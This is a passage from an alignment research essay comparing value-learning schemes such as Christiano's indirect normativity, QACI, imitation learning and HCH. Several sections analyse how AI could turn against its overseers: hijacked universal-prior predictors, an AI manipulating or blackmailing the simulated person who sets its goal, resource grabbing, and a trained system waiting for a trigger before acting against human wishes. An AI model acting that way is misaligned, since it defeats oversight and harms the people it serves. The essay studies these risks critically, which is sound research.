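Christiano said this was not an adequate solution, but claimed it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. In the discussion he added that nobody should want to run an AI with this goal, but that a precise proposal lets people state their objections precisely. He also thought it made sense, with catastrophe threatening, to delegate the philosophy to someone with more time. A commenter replied that people might as well solve the problem themselves, and compared the plan to building a city on the Moon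 to fix global warming.

The simulated Mara's position could also change what she asks for, even if her values don't drift over a long reflection. If she wants to be comfortable, she now wants comfort for her simulated self, and she might reward the AI for looking after simulated people instead of living ones. Christiano expected that anyone who found herself with an infinitely powerful computer would realise she was hypothetical, and might then change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

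### When the shortest program isn't the person

The scheme assumes that the shortest program matching the recordings is a program for Mara. A year before he published the scheme, Christiano warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that this might be false. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour will consist mainly of that description, and we will have learned nothing about the person alone.

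*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists several programs that would all predict what someone types next. One simulates her and her immediate surroundings, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning and picks out her keyboard. The third takes vastly longer to run, but length is all that counts, and the beginning of the universe may be much easier to describe than a room with a person in it. Its total length is

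$$\ell(\text{physics}) + \ell(\text{initial state}) + \ell(\text{where to find her typing}),$$

and this could be less than the length of a direct description of her brain.

A program that simulates the universe would contain the real Mara, but a problem arises when the definition connects the program to $T$. Mara never used an infinitely fast computer in the history of the universe, so the program also needs a rule for inserting new inputs into that history. The recordings show only how the rule handles inputs that Mara actually received. Two programs could agree on every recording and disagree about everything that happens once she is using $T$.

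In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano answers a related worry that minds are too fragile to specify. He argues that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly damaged brain simulation makes bad predictions and observation quickly rules it out. This argument works well against programs that are nearly Mara, since they would soon make a visible mistake. It doesn't address a program that reproduces the recordings by some other method and then behaves differently from Mara.

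Christiano later gave up this part of the scheme, saying that "realistically the box part was never necessary". That leaves the basic definition in *Indirect decision theory*, which relies on a person's judgement after idealised reflection and needs no recordings or search for a program. Christiano calls this "explicit" extrapolation when it means finding out what someone would actually do in a favourable setting. He also came to think that designers shouldn't define values through a description of a mind, but should use the description only to convey an instruction such as doing what people want. Following that instruction will often mean asking them when the time comes.

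This makes the scheme more robust, because a system with a slightly wrong description of "ask Mara" would probably still ask her, whereas one with a slightly wrong description of her values could order the wrong dinner for ever. But the scheme is no longer precise, because without the box the system has to understand for itself what counts as idealised reflection.

### Finding an answer in the world

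Tamsin Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI, pronounced "quashy"), keeps the precision but changes how the definition identifies the person. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* collects the posts on the plan, most of which appeared on the website of Leake's organisation, Orthogonal.

Suppose Mara is the user. A program generates a very large random file, a gigabyte in one version, and sends it to her computer as the question. She thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI starts running only after that. Her actual answer doesn't need to be useful, because the AI's goal depends on what she would have answered if the file had instead asked, for example, what the AI's utility function should be.

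The random file identifies one computer on one day, because a gigabyte of random data is extremely unlikely to turn up anywhere else by chance. The AI could learn about Mara from sources other than the file, such as a scan of her brain. It can't influence her real answer, because that day ended before the AI started.

A day isn't long enough to solve moral philosophy, so Mara can answer with a formula that contains another question to herself. The first simulated Mara writes down what she has worked out, the next starts the same day with those notes, and this repeats until one of them is satisfied. No simulated Mara lives through centuries of reflection, as she does in Christiano's scheme, because each lives only that one day and passes on her notes.

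The mathematics appears in a later post by Leake and Persson, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. They consider all the universes that a program could generate and look for the question file $b$ in each. To find it they use pairs of functions. The function $f$ splits a state of the world $\omega$ into the file and everything else, $\tau$, and $g$ puts a different file $b'$ back in the same place:

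$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau), \qquad g(b', \tau) = \omega'.$$

The laws of physics then carry the altered world $\omega'$ forward, and another pair of functions finds the answer in it. Many pairs will fit, so each gets a weight of roughly

$$\text{simplicity of } (f,g) \;\times\; \text{closeness in time of } \omega \;\times\; \frac{\text{past shared by } \omega \text{ and } \omega'}{\text{running time of } f \text{ and } g}.$$

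This directly addresses the difficulty about the whole-universe program. The definition still depends on physics, but $g$ is an explicit rule for giving Mara an input she never received. Whether $g$ would do what the designers intend is much less clear. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that an earlier version of these functions would return garbage in the immense majority of worlds, but expresses hope that the cases that work will outweigh the noise. When a commenter asked whether the counterfactuals were properly defined, Leake replied that the definition might be wrong but did at least define something.

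Long chains of notes have a more ordinary problem. In a chain of a million days, the simulated Mara might get hit by a lorry on her lunchtime walk, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send gibberish that the AI reads as mathematics. If each day has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the notes, the chain survives with probability

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.37.$$

Leake suggests asking a thousand copies of Mara slightly different versions of each question and discarding answers that are garbled or missing. This should deal with accidents like the dropped coffee, since they won't happen to every copy. But the copies are all the same person, so a bad idea that persuades one may well persuade the rest. Leake admits to having no solution to this problem but thinks it unlikely.

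### Agents inside the prior

One objection to these schemes concerns the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a hypothetical person who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room. Other people want to act on her conclusions now, so they give a stream of data to a predictor that uses the universal prior and ask it to predict what she will say. The predictor keeps every program that fits the data so far.

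Some of those programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (the Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior) argues that such beings could take control of the prediction. They would discover that their physics is simple and infer that a program simulating their universe has a fair amount of weight in other people's universal priors. They would then work out which part of their universe such a program might read as its output, perhaps one cell sampled at regular intervals. They would run simulations to find civilisations that are about to base an important decision on a universal prior. To keep their program among the best predictors, they would write the correct data to the output until the crucial moment, and then write whatever serves their own aims.

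The essay's estimates are meant to make it seem less absurd that a whole universe with scheming inhabitants could be a shorter explanation of Mara's typing than Mara herself. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The essay's rough guess is that this rule, a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life and a way of reading off the output might together take about 16 bytes. Its cautious range for universes with such beings is 10 to 1,000 bytes. Its estimate for specifying our situation, in which people use a particular version of the prior for an important decision, is at least a megabyte. A program that points directly at Mara's keyboard has to include this information, which makes it longer. The beings in a simulated universe can work it out for themselves without adding to the program's length.

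A program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly, because the cheating isn't written into the program. The program contains only the physics that produces the beings who decide to cheat.

Well-known theorems limit the number of prediction errors but don't rule out an error about the AI's goal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a result by Marcus Hutter that, for any deterministic computable sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes the number of errors only by a constant. These guarantees suit a forecaster who makes predictions forever and can tolerate a limited number of mistakes. Christiano's scheme depends on one number at the end, so a hijacked program could satisfy the theorem even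 if its one wrong prediction is about the AI's goal.

A critic in *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the beings couldn't carry out their plan because they can't know how their universe's program produces its output. If the program has 80 output instructions and each could do one of three things, there are $3^{80}$ possibilities, about $10^{38}$, and the beings can't observe anything that shows which is right. However intelligent they are, they can't on average guess better than the prior. Christiano replies that they don't have to pick one. Most output rules produce nothing that anyone could control, so the beings can ignore those and influence many of the others at once, for instance by arranging star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern or by running experiments at unprecedented energies. A rule that reads one camera on Earth is also a tiny fraction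 of the possibilities, and nobody designed the camera to be read this way.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 reassessment by a former sceptic, concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed. The universal prior doesn't inherently favour observations from a robot or a brain over observations from the inside of a star. A hypothesis about beings who target decision-makers explains, with little added complexity, why the observations come from a decision-maker. For these beings to succeed, their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power to spare, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. The essay tentatively concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

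Nobody can measure the program lengths this depends on, and I don't much trust either side's estimates. How the prior is used matters as much as the odds of a hijacking. Someone who uses an approximate version only for forecasting can hope that the approximation leaves the hijackers out. But Christiano's scheme makes the shortest program part of the goal's definition, so if that program is hijacked, a more capable AI will only estimate the hijackers' number more accurately.

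QACI includes some defences. In Leake and Persson's version, an object $x$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\sum \frac{1}{\left(2^{|i|}\,(n+1)\right)^2},$$

where the sum runs over every program $i$ and number of steps $n$ such that the program has produced $x$ after $n$ steps. Slow programs therefore lose weight as well as long ones. The penalty is mild, however. A program that needs $10^{100}$ steps loses about as much weight as one that is a few hundred bits longer, which is very little next to a megabyte.

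They also favour the matching world-states closest in time, to stop attackers from taking over the search by making their own copies of the file. An answer counts only if it begins with a signature, a code calculated from the answer and the question by a deliberately slow procedure. The signature makes it harder for the functions that search for Mara's answer to invent an answer instead of finding hers. It would give less protection against beings with plenty of computing power, who could calculate the signature too.

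### Threats and influence

Even if the definition picks out Mara, the AI has an incentive to influence her decision, because she chooses the number it is trying to maximize. If she simulates the AI to see how it behaves, it might influence her from inside that simulation and get her to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. A commenter in *formalizing value extrapolation* thought this was a strong argument against any kind of indirect normativity.

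One reply was that the simulated people should keep the AI out at first, neither running it nor taking input from it, as they would with any other dangerous program. Christiano added that they would let it in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. A later comment argued that the AI's behaviour should affect the number but not the people who decide how to calculate it. If Mara and her colleagues settle on a rule before they look at the AI, it can raise the number only by doing well under that rule. However, they then have to choose a good rule without having examined the AI.

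Threats are harder to keep out. *an argument against indirect normativity* reports that Christiano agreed that a new objection to his scheme was serious, but the post doesn't spell the objection out. The objection combines the scheme with "basilisks", a subject the forum had banned at the time. These are thought experiments in which an agent tries to control people's decisions by threatening them, even if the agent doesn't exist yet or can't otherwise affect them. Presumably the worry is that Mara, with unlimited computing power, could discover such a threat and give in to it. For example, an agent might commit itself to torturing simulated people unless she reports the number it wants. An ordinary person is fairly safe from such threats because she can't work out in detail what distant or hypothetical agents would do, but the scheme gives Mara the means to do so.

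One commenter replied that this problem isn't specific to indirect normativity, because any AI that reasons about other agents in a similar way is open to blackmail until someone finds a robust way to refuse, and nobody yet knew how to describe one. Another commenter doubted that blackmail differs in principle from ordinary bargaining. On that view, Mara should learn to bargain well and avoid strong opponents until she has. The same commenter thought the AI might be more exposed than she is, since it could lose a bargain and abandon her definition altogether.

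I find the second reply only partly reassuring. Mara can refuse to think about other agents for as long as she likes, but she has to recognise the danger before she has thought about it very much. Leake and Persson tentatively suggest a possible safeguard in the mathematics. The search finds many possible locations for Mara's answer, so their AI has to combine many scoring rules. It would do this by a bargaining method meant to weaken threats between the rules, instead of averaging them.

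### Estimating a number nobody will see

The AI can't calculate $U$, so in practice it acts on an estimate, but it is unclear what makes an estimate of $U$ good. Mathematicians can't calculate the exact number of primes below $x = 2^{2^{100}}$ either, but they can prove that the formula $x/\ln x$ gives it to within about one part in $10^{30}$. No comparable theorem exists for what Mara would conclude after a thousand years with an infinite computer. Nobody will ever learn the true value of $U$, so the AI can't improve its estimates by checking them. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and the value of $U$ is a logical consequence of its definition.

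Christiano hoped that the AI could at least match our reasoning. We can tell that $U$ would be low if the AI tortured people, so an AI as clever as we are should also be able to tell. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* tested this hope with an example. Suppose the designers replace the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and an instruction to search through all possible data until something matches the hash. The new definition picks out the same person and the same number, and we still know that she would object to torture. But an AI that can't recover the scans from the hash can't learn this from the definition. So the AI's estimates depend on how the designers write the definition, even when the number it defines stays the same.

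Christiano replied that the AI could use people's models of each other, or just ask them. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and it was unclear what it should ask if nobody could define "torture" for it. That part of the objection has weakened since 2012, as a current language model can already predict that Mara would object to torture without her brain scans. Harder cases remain, such as whether a much wiser Mara would eat chicken. Wise people disagree on that question, and no one can check a model's guess about her answer.

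An AI that starts out ignorant of $U$ has good reason to gather computing power, which would help it find out what $U$ is. Several people in the discussion worried that it might use up the world in the process and learn only afterwards that Mara would have minded. Leake expects a QACI system to be careful, because it can guess early on that its user, whatever else she wants, dislikes irreversible damage. A sceptic responded that if designers knew how to make an AI reliably careful at that stage, they would already have solved most of the problem. Another reader feared the opposite, that the AI would be so unsure of its goal that it would do nothing.

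*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that if the process ends at a utility function $U'$ that is close to the right one, $U$, the world that is best according to $U'$ may still be terrible according to $U$. The essay also argues that technical choices in the scheme are really moral choices. For example, hunger makes its author less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulated person, but the capacity to be hungry may also be part of what makes people sympathise with others. Someone has to decide whether to include it, and the decision could affect everything the simulated person concludes. The essay considers the possibility that the right values are so compelling that almost any thinker would eventually find them, in which case these choices wouldn't matter much. That may be true, but relying on it would be a big risk.

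### Can a process that might fail define value?

Armstrong's more basic objection is that a process like Christiano's can't be the definition of human values, because we can already describe ways in which it might go wrong. The simulated people might pressure each other until everyone agrees, or an ideal environment might twist them in ways that nobody predicted. They might also approve of a world that looks wonderful on inspection but is horrible to live in. When we call these outcomes failures and suggest precautions against them, we are using a standard from outside the process. If human values were by definition whatever the process produced, it couldn't get them wrong.

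This seems right as a point about meaning, but the process may still be useful as a target. A thermometer can stick, so its reading isn't what we mean by temperature, but people still use thermometers to control boilers. A boiler's owner can notice that the house is freezing and replace the thermometer, whereas an AI that maximises $U$ has no reason to make a similar correction. If pressure from her colleagues has worn the simulated Mara down, the number she reports is still the AI's goal.

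One reply is that the people inside the process can discuss its failures as well as we can. They could seal off parts of their own project and watch them from outside for signs of trouble, so they could prevent any failure that we can foresee. Armstrong calls this an almost fully general counterargument, because any problem can be left to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the failures himself, and he didn't trust other people to think of them just because they were in an ideal setting. They might also think of them too late, after they had changed themselves. Including many different people would bring in more ideas but make conflict between them more likely.

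A more moderate reply is that the participants only need to start with the most important considerations and can work out the rest from there. Armstrong broadly agreed, though he thought a theory of human values would supply some of those considerations directly. Someone else asked why people today would be better at solving these problems than their simulated successors. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us now much better than the pressures on simulated people, and that we agree with our present values more than with values we might come to have. He would therefore work on values early and leave technical problems to the simulation. This reverses much of Christiano's proposal, which was to put off the philosophy until someone had time for it.

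The November 2025 essay *Legitimate Deliberation* looks for the missing standard. It is a variation on coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The essay uses "legitimacy" for whatever makes reasoning good, which is meant to include logical validity and consistent probabilities as special cases. If someone could define legitimacy precisely, designers could write it into the goal and have the AI disregard any deliberation that lacked it. Until then, Christiano's definition would accept a number from a simulated Mara who had found a good argument for no longer caring about chickens, and also from one who had stopped caring because she was tired of the subject.

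## Can an AI be trained to imitate one person?

To imitate Mara, designers record the situations she meets and what she does in them, then train a system to choose as she would. They don't need her conclusions, so they don't have to decide what counts as good deliberation.

The main attraction of imitation is safety. An imitator doesn't search for high scores, as a system that maximises an inferred goal does, so nothing pushes it towards actions no person would consider. It repeats Mara's faults, but people already know how to cope with faults like hers.

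Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and training works against poor imitations. This is a good reason to fear imitators less than long-term planners. But nobody has had the means to take over the world easily, so the fact that nobody has done it is weaker evidence than it seems. The argument is strongest when the imitator has roughly the same powers as the person it imitates.

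It also assumes that the imitation stays accurate in the situations the system's actions lead to, which Mara's records may not cover.

### How small mistakes grow

The simplest training method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as ordinary prediction. Given a situation from Mara's records, the system predicts what she did. Suppose it is wrong once in a thousand decisions, an error rate of $e = 0.001$. It then makes $T = 1{,}000$ decisions in running her household, each with a loss of at most 1. If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, the expected total loss would be about $Te = 1$.

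But suppose the system forgets to answer a friend's invitation. It now has to deal with an offended friend, and because Mara always answers invitations, her records don't show how she would do that. A second mistake becomes more likely, and then a third. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the extra cost is at most

$$T^2 e = 1{,}000^2 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000.$$

This bound is not reassuring, since a system that makes 1,000 decisions can't get more than 1,000 wrong. The bound is somewhat pessimistic here. Even if the first mistake ruined every later decision, the system would get about 370 wrong on average, because it would often make several hundred correct decisions first. That is still hundreds of times more than if errors didn't compound.

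The usual remedy is to let the system act during training and ask the demonstrator what she would have done in the situations it reached. Mara then has to say how she would placate the offended friend. If she could recover from any single mistake while adding about 1 to the total, the total falls back to roughly $Te$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that behaviour cloning can often manage without this help. Their version uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the system for giving a low probability to what the demonstrator actually did. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator falls short of her by no more than

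$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the most that a whole episode can be worth, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the system can choose from. The length of the episode matters only through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. When each decision can be worth up to 1, $R$ equals $T$, so the shortfall grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. The proof limits the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an episode. If that chance is small, the imitator seldom reaches a situation she never faced. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't make the imitators worse.

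The result holds only if an episode's total value has a limit and the demonstrator's true policy is among those the system can learn. The system must also use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, so that a longer episode doesn't give it more rules to learn. Finally, the demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation, which Mara probably doesn't. For a demonstrator who varies, Foster and colleagues prove a worse result. Going from 10 decisions per episode to 1,000 can multiply the number of episodes needed for a given total shortfall by 10,000, instead of by 100 for a consistent demonstrator.

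A more basic problem is that these results assume many separate episodes, such as a robot walking the same track hundreds of times, but Mara's marriage and career happen only once.

### Asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator designed for an environment that never resets. The imitator keeps training indefinitely, but it queries the person it imitates less and less often.

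The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees her act. At each step it ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action $a$, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives:

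$$\pi^i(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{kept}} \pi'(a).$$

These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator. The table gives an invented example with two kept models of Mara.

| Situation | Action | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dinner | Chicken | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | Lentils | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
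| | Ask Mara | | | 0.05 |
| First offer of cultivated meat | Accept | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Refuse | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| | Ask Mara | | | 0.85 |

Mara wavers between chicken and lentils for an ordinary dinner, but the imitator rarely queries her about it because the models agree on how likely she is to choose each one. It usually queries her about cultivated meat because the models' predictions differ. A single probability from a behavioural simulation can't show whether the uncertainty comes from Mara's own wavering or from differences between the models.

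The imitator is guaranteed to keep the true model forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is that model's prior weight. As long as it does, its choices converge to the demonstrator's. Its probability of asking also shrinks towards zero over time. An event that would have been sufficiently unlikely if Mara had made every decision herself remains unlikely when the imitator acts for her, and nobody has to list the dangerous events beforehand.

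In practice the numbers in the guarantee are very weak. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of available actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

If there are two actions, the true model has a prior weight of one in a thousand, and the risk of losing it is 1%, then $\alpha$ is one in 100,000 and the right-hand side is about $5 \times 10^{19}$. A system that made one decision a second could ask Mara about every decision for a hundred times the age of the universe without exceeding the bound. The guarantee about unlikely events is similarly loose, because an event must be extremely improbable for Mara before the theorem guarantees that it is even moderately improbable for the imitator.

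The method did much better in a toy example, in which the imitator learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients by imitating an employee. It began with about half a million models of her. Over 32,768 steps it asked her for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The example assumed that the employee's true policy was on the imitator's list, which is the hardest assumption to satisfy for a real person. If Mara's true policy isn't on the list, the remaining models might all make the same wrong prediction, and the imitator would act without asking. Designers also have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. The results about how events unfold assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, but a friend may respond differently to Mara's condolence letter after learning that a machine wrote it.

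### What the records can't rule out

An imitator that never asks its demonstrator for guidance has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how large that probability can be under a universal prior. Any program that fits Mara's records has a variant with an added instruction to pursue some reward by any means once a certain event has happened. If the event has never happened, both programs fit the records equally well. The variant is longer by some number of bits $\Delta$, so its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.

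This hardly matters for a pure imitator. If $\Delta$ is 50, the altered program has about $10^{-15}$ of the original's weight, so the imitator will almost never follow it. It matters much more if designers want better performance than Mara's and train a second system to maximise a reward, with a penalty for straying from what the imitator would do. Developers of language models commonly use this kind of penalty, which can be measured in bits. The second system could wait for the event and then behave as Mara never would, for a total penalty of about 50 bits over its whole lifetime. The penalty won't prevent this if the reward outweighs it.

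More records help only very slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by fine-tuning a language model with a penalty like this. The model exploited the fact that the imitator seldom rules out simple behaviour. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

In theory, the imitator that asks for help would fix this, because it gives zero probability to any action that even one of the models it keeps rules out. But the ideal version would take far too much computation to run. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimising risky. There are proofs about this agent's safety and performance, but no one has yet worked out a version that a computer could run.

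Recent experiments suggest that caution may be particularly hard to copy. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares imitators of a safe teacher with imitators of a teacher that ignores safety. The tasks included flying a simulated quadcopter and using a language model to manage customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. An imitator of Mara might therefore be as competent as she is in a new situation but less cautious.

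### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes an objection that would apply even if the system matched Mara on every test. Training rewards the system for predicting her, and predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. Suppose Mara writes a list of numbers, each followed by its prime factors. She can produce "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 by 97, but a system that has to predict what follows 8633 must factor it. Mara can also make up a nonsense word easily, but a mind that could predict which word she was about to invent would have to understand her extremely well.

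Yudkowsky compares a system that predicts a person's behaviour to an actress who knows someone well enough to act out that person's mistakes without being prone to them herself. A system that imitates a person perfectly might likewise be a different and more capable mind.

Several commenters accepted that prediction continues to reward ability beyond the human level but thought Yudkowsky's conclusion went too far. Even if predicting people is harder than being one, a trained system may never get good enough at it to surpass humans. The task's difficulty also doesn't show how the system thinks. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that training a system to predict people doesn't guarantee that its ability will stop at theirs. Even this reading is a problem for value learning, because years of accurate imitation wouldn't show that the imitator has Mara's motives.

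An AI that imitates a person well isn't necessarily dangerous, and Cohen and Hutter answer several arguments that it would be. One is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planning routine, which might start planning for itself. They reply that such a routine takes a goal, some available actions and their effects, and returns a plan. If the system works out which emails the person it imitates would send to organise a protest, the result is just numbers in memory, and nothing inside the system sends the emails.

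A subtler worry is that part of the system might imitate Mara during training only so that it could pursue its own aims later. But during training, the only useful thing this part could do is approve the output of another part that really imitates her. They argue that something much simpler could do the same job, so training should replace this part with it. They acknowledge that this argument depends on the system's architecture and isn't conclusive.

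They also reject David Krueger's suggestion that imitators will drift towards ruthless efficiency because "achieve this" is a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would". Mara's records show half-hearted effort throughout, so a model that switched to perfect efficiency only in certain contexts would be more complicated than one that always acted like her. This reply works well for situations like those in the records, but is less reassuring about situations that have never come up, where Cohen's own work with Bengio shows that the records can't rule out simple alternatives.

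### Training an emulation on old brain data

Cole Wyeth accepts Yudkowsky's argument but thinks designers can work around it. His essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) proposes training a system to imitate one person so thoroughly that it becomes an emulation of her, without first mapping her brain.

Wyeth first distinguishes producing a sample from calculating a probability. One run of an emulation produces something Mara might say. But finding out that she would give a particular reply one time in a million would take millions of runs or a cleverer method. An ordinary imitator has to estimate such probabilities, so training rewards the actress's extra skills. But if Mara's next action were certain, simulating her once would predict it perfectly, and those skills would give no advantage.

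He therefore wants to give the learner detailed recordings of Mara's brain and body, along with her situation. Very recent recordings would make prediction too easy, because the learner could detect a decision that Mara had already made. So the designers supply older recordings as training goes on. The learner might start with her brain activity from a moment ago and later get only the activity from several minutes ago. To predict what she does now, it has to model how her brain has changed since then, and an emulation would be one accurate way to do that.

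The idea is ingenious, but old and very fresh recordings cause opposite problems. The older the recording, the less certain Mara's action is, because it depends more on noise in her brain and on what has happened since. That uncertainty again favours an actress. When the recording is very fresh, detecting a decision is easier than simulating one. Wyeth hopes that the learner will start simulating at some age between these extremes and continue as the recordings get older. That might happen, but nobody has tried it.

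Wyeth considers the outside world the biggest obstacle. If the doorbell rings after the recording ends, a learner with no information about the outside world has to predict both the doorbell and Mara's response, and may become a general predictor of the world. To prevent this, the designers would have to give the learner every input that reaches her, which means recording her in a carefully constructed environment. Christiano's closed room served much the same purpose.

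He also insists on training the system from scratch. A large language model has many abilities Mara lacks, so fine-tuning one could produce the capable actress the scheme is meant to avoid. A system trained from scratch probably wouldn't start out much cleverer than Mara, even if everything else went wrong. When a commenter described imitating people by giving a language model a very long prompt, Wyeth replied that this would probably generalise even worse than fine-tuning.

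Starting from scratch makes the shortage of data much worse. If Mara talked at 150 words a minute throughout the roughly 140 hours of imaging that the Stanford project plans for each person, she would say about 1.3 million words, a tiny fraction of what language models learn from. Wyeth expects the method to scale worse than ordinary AI training in any case, so he would like a pause on more dangerous systems while people develop it.

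Another commenter suggested extracting a model of Mara from an AI's model of the whole world, much as in Soares's design. The system could use everything it had learned about physics and psychology and update its picture of her as she changed. Wyeth agreed this might work but thought it technically harder than imitation.

### Does an aligned system have to contain an emulation?

Wyeth also has a more ambitious reason for wanting an emulation. He thinks it is very difficult in practice to build an agent that is smarter than a typical person and aligned with her without building it around an emulation of her, explicitly or not. He finds it plausible, though less certain, that a perfectly aligned successor must be an emulation.

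Suppose a household system learns what Mara wants by watching her and asking questions. As it takes on more varied tasks, it needs a better model of her. If the system succeeds, Wyeth expects this model to eventually become a full emulation, perhaps without trivial details such as how she bends her wrist when flossing.

He raises several counterexamples to the claim himself. One is that parents care about their children without being copies of them. He answers that parents shape their children's values to resemble their own and have sophisticated models of their children. Another is that friends care about each other, but he thinks closeness between friends consists largely of simulating each other, which would support his view.

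These answers stretch the word "emulation" too far. A good friend can order Mara's dinner, guess what will upset her and know when to ask, with a very rough picture of how her mind works. If that is enough, an aligned agent needs only a good model of the person it serves, which is a much weaker and more plausible claim. The example of parents is also stronger than Wyeth allows, because it involves a more capable agent looking after a less capable one. Although parents shape their children, many still support a child whose values turn out very different from theirs.

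Wyeth accepts altruists as another possible exception, since someone whose only aim is to reduce suffering might be just as happy with an emulation of a like-minded friend as with one of herself. But he suspects that any two altruists would build slightly different ideal worlds. He also grants that a confined superintelligence could prove theorems for people without emulating them, though he doubts that anyone could safely use it for much else.

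A commenter objected that any powerful system that deals with people will model them accurately, whether or not it is aligned with them. Wyeth replied that having a model of someone differs from making it central to one's decisions. The distinction is fair, since a con artist may understand his victim very well, but it doesn't follow that the model has to be an emulation.

Participants in the thread disagreed more fundamentally about what values are. If there are facts about how to turn Mara's feelings, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences, a capable system might work out those preferences without running a copy of her. It might even do better than an emulation, which could lack the ability or patience for the philosophy. Wyeth doubts such facts exist. He thinks a person's values may be about as complex as her mind, in which case evaluating them exactly would require running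 her mind.

Even if he is right about that, Mara is alive and can answer for herself. Wyeth concedes that a pointer to a person is probably much simpler than a model of her, although he doesn't know how to construct one. A system with a reliable pointer could ask Mara instead of copying her. It would need something like an emulation only for decisions that were too fast, too numerous or too strange to put to her. That makes the necessity claim plausible for a system that acts on its own at great speed, but not for every system that serves her well.

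### Mara consulting Mara

An emulation or perfect imitator of Mara reasons only as well as she does. Christiano has proposed a scheme called HCH for getting better answers from the same person. The name stands for "humans consulting HCH" and is recursive because the process is recursive.

Mara receives a question and has, say, an hour to answer it. She can send smaller questions to simulated copies of herself, and each copy also has an hour and can consult more copies. If the question is whether her city should ban battery cages for hens, she might ask one copy how much the hens suffer, another what would happen to the price of eggs, and a third what farmers would do instead. If every copy sends out three questions and this continues for ten levels, the number of Maras is

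$$1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{10} = 88{,}573.$$

Together, the copies do about ten years of continuous thinking, but the whole process takes about 11 hours if all the copies at each level work at the same time. As in QACI, no copy has to think for long.

In practice, a trained model would take the place of the copies. Designers would first train it to answer as Mara does, then let her use it as an assistant. With its help, she could answer harder questions. The designers would then train a new model on those answers and repeat the process. If the imitation were perfect at every stage, the models would approach HCH.

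The scheme assumes that Mara can split hard problems into parts that someone can handle in an hour. This seems reasonable for checking a budget, but less so for an insight that normally takes months of immersion in a subject. The scheme also needs a way to catch mistakes. If each of the 88,573 copies independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake, the chance that none did would be about $10^{-39}$. Mara could have some copies check others, but they would share her blind spots, as in QACI.

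HCH also requires far better imitation than is now possible. On unfamiliar questions, each of the thousands of current simulations in a tree might answer like a typical survey respondent instead of the person it is meant to imitate.

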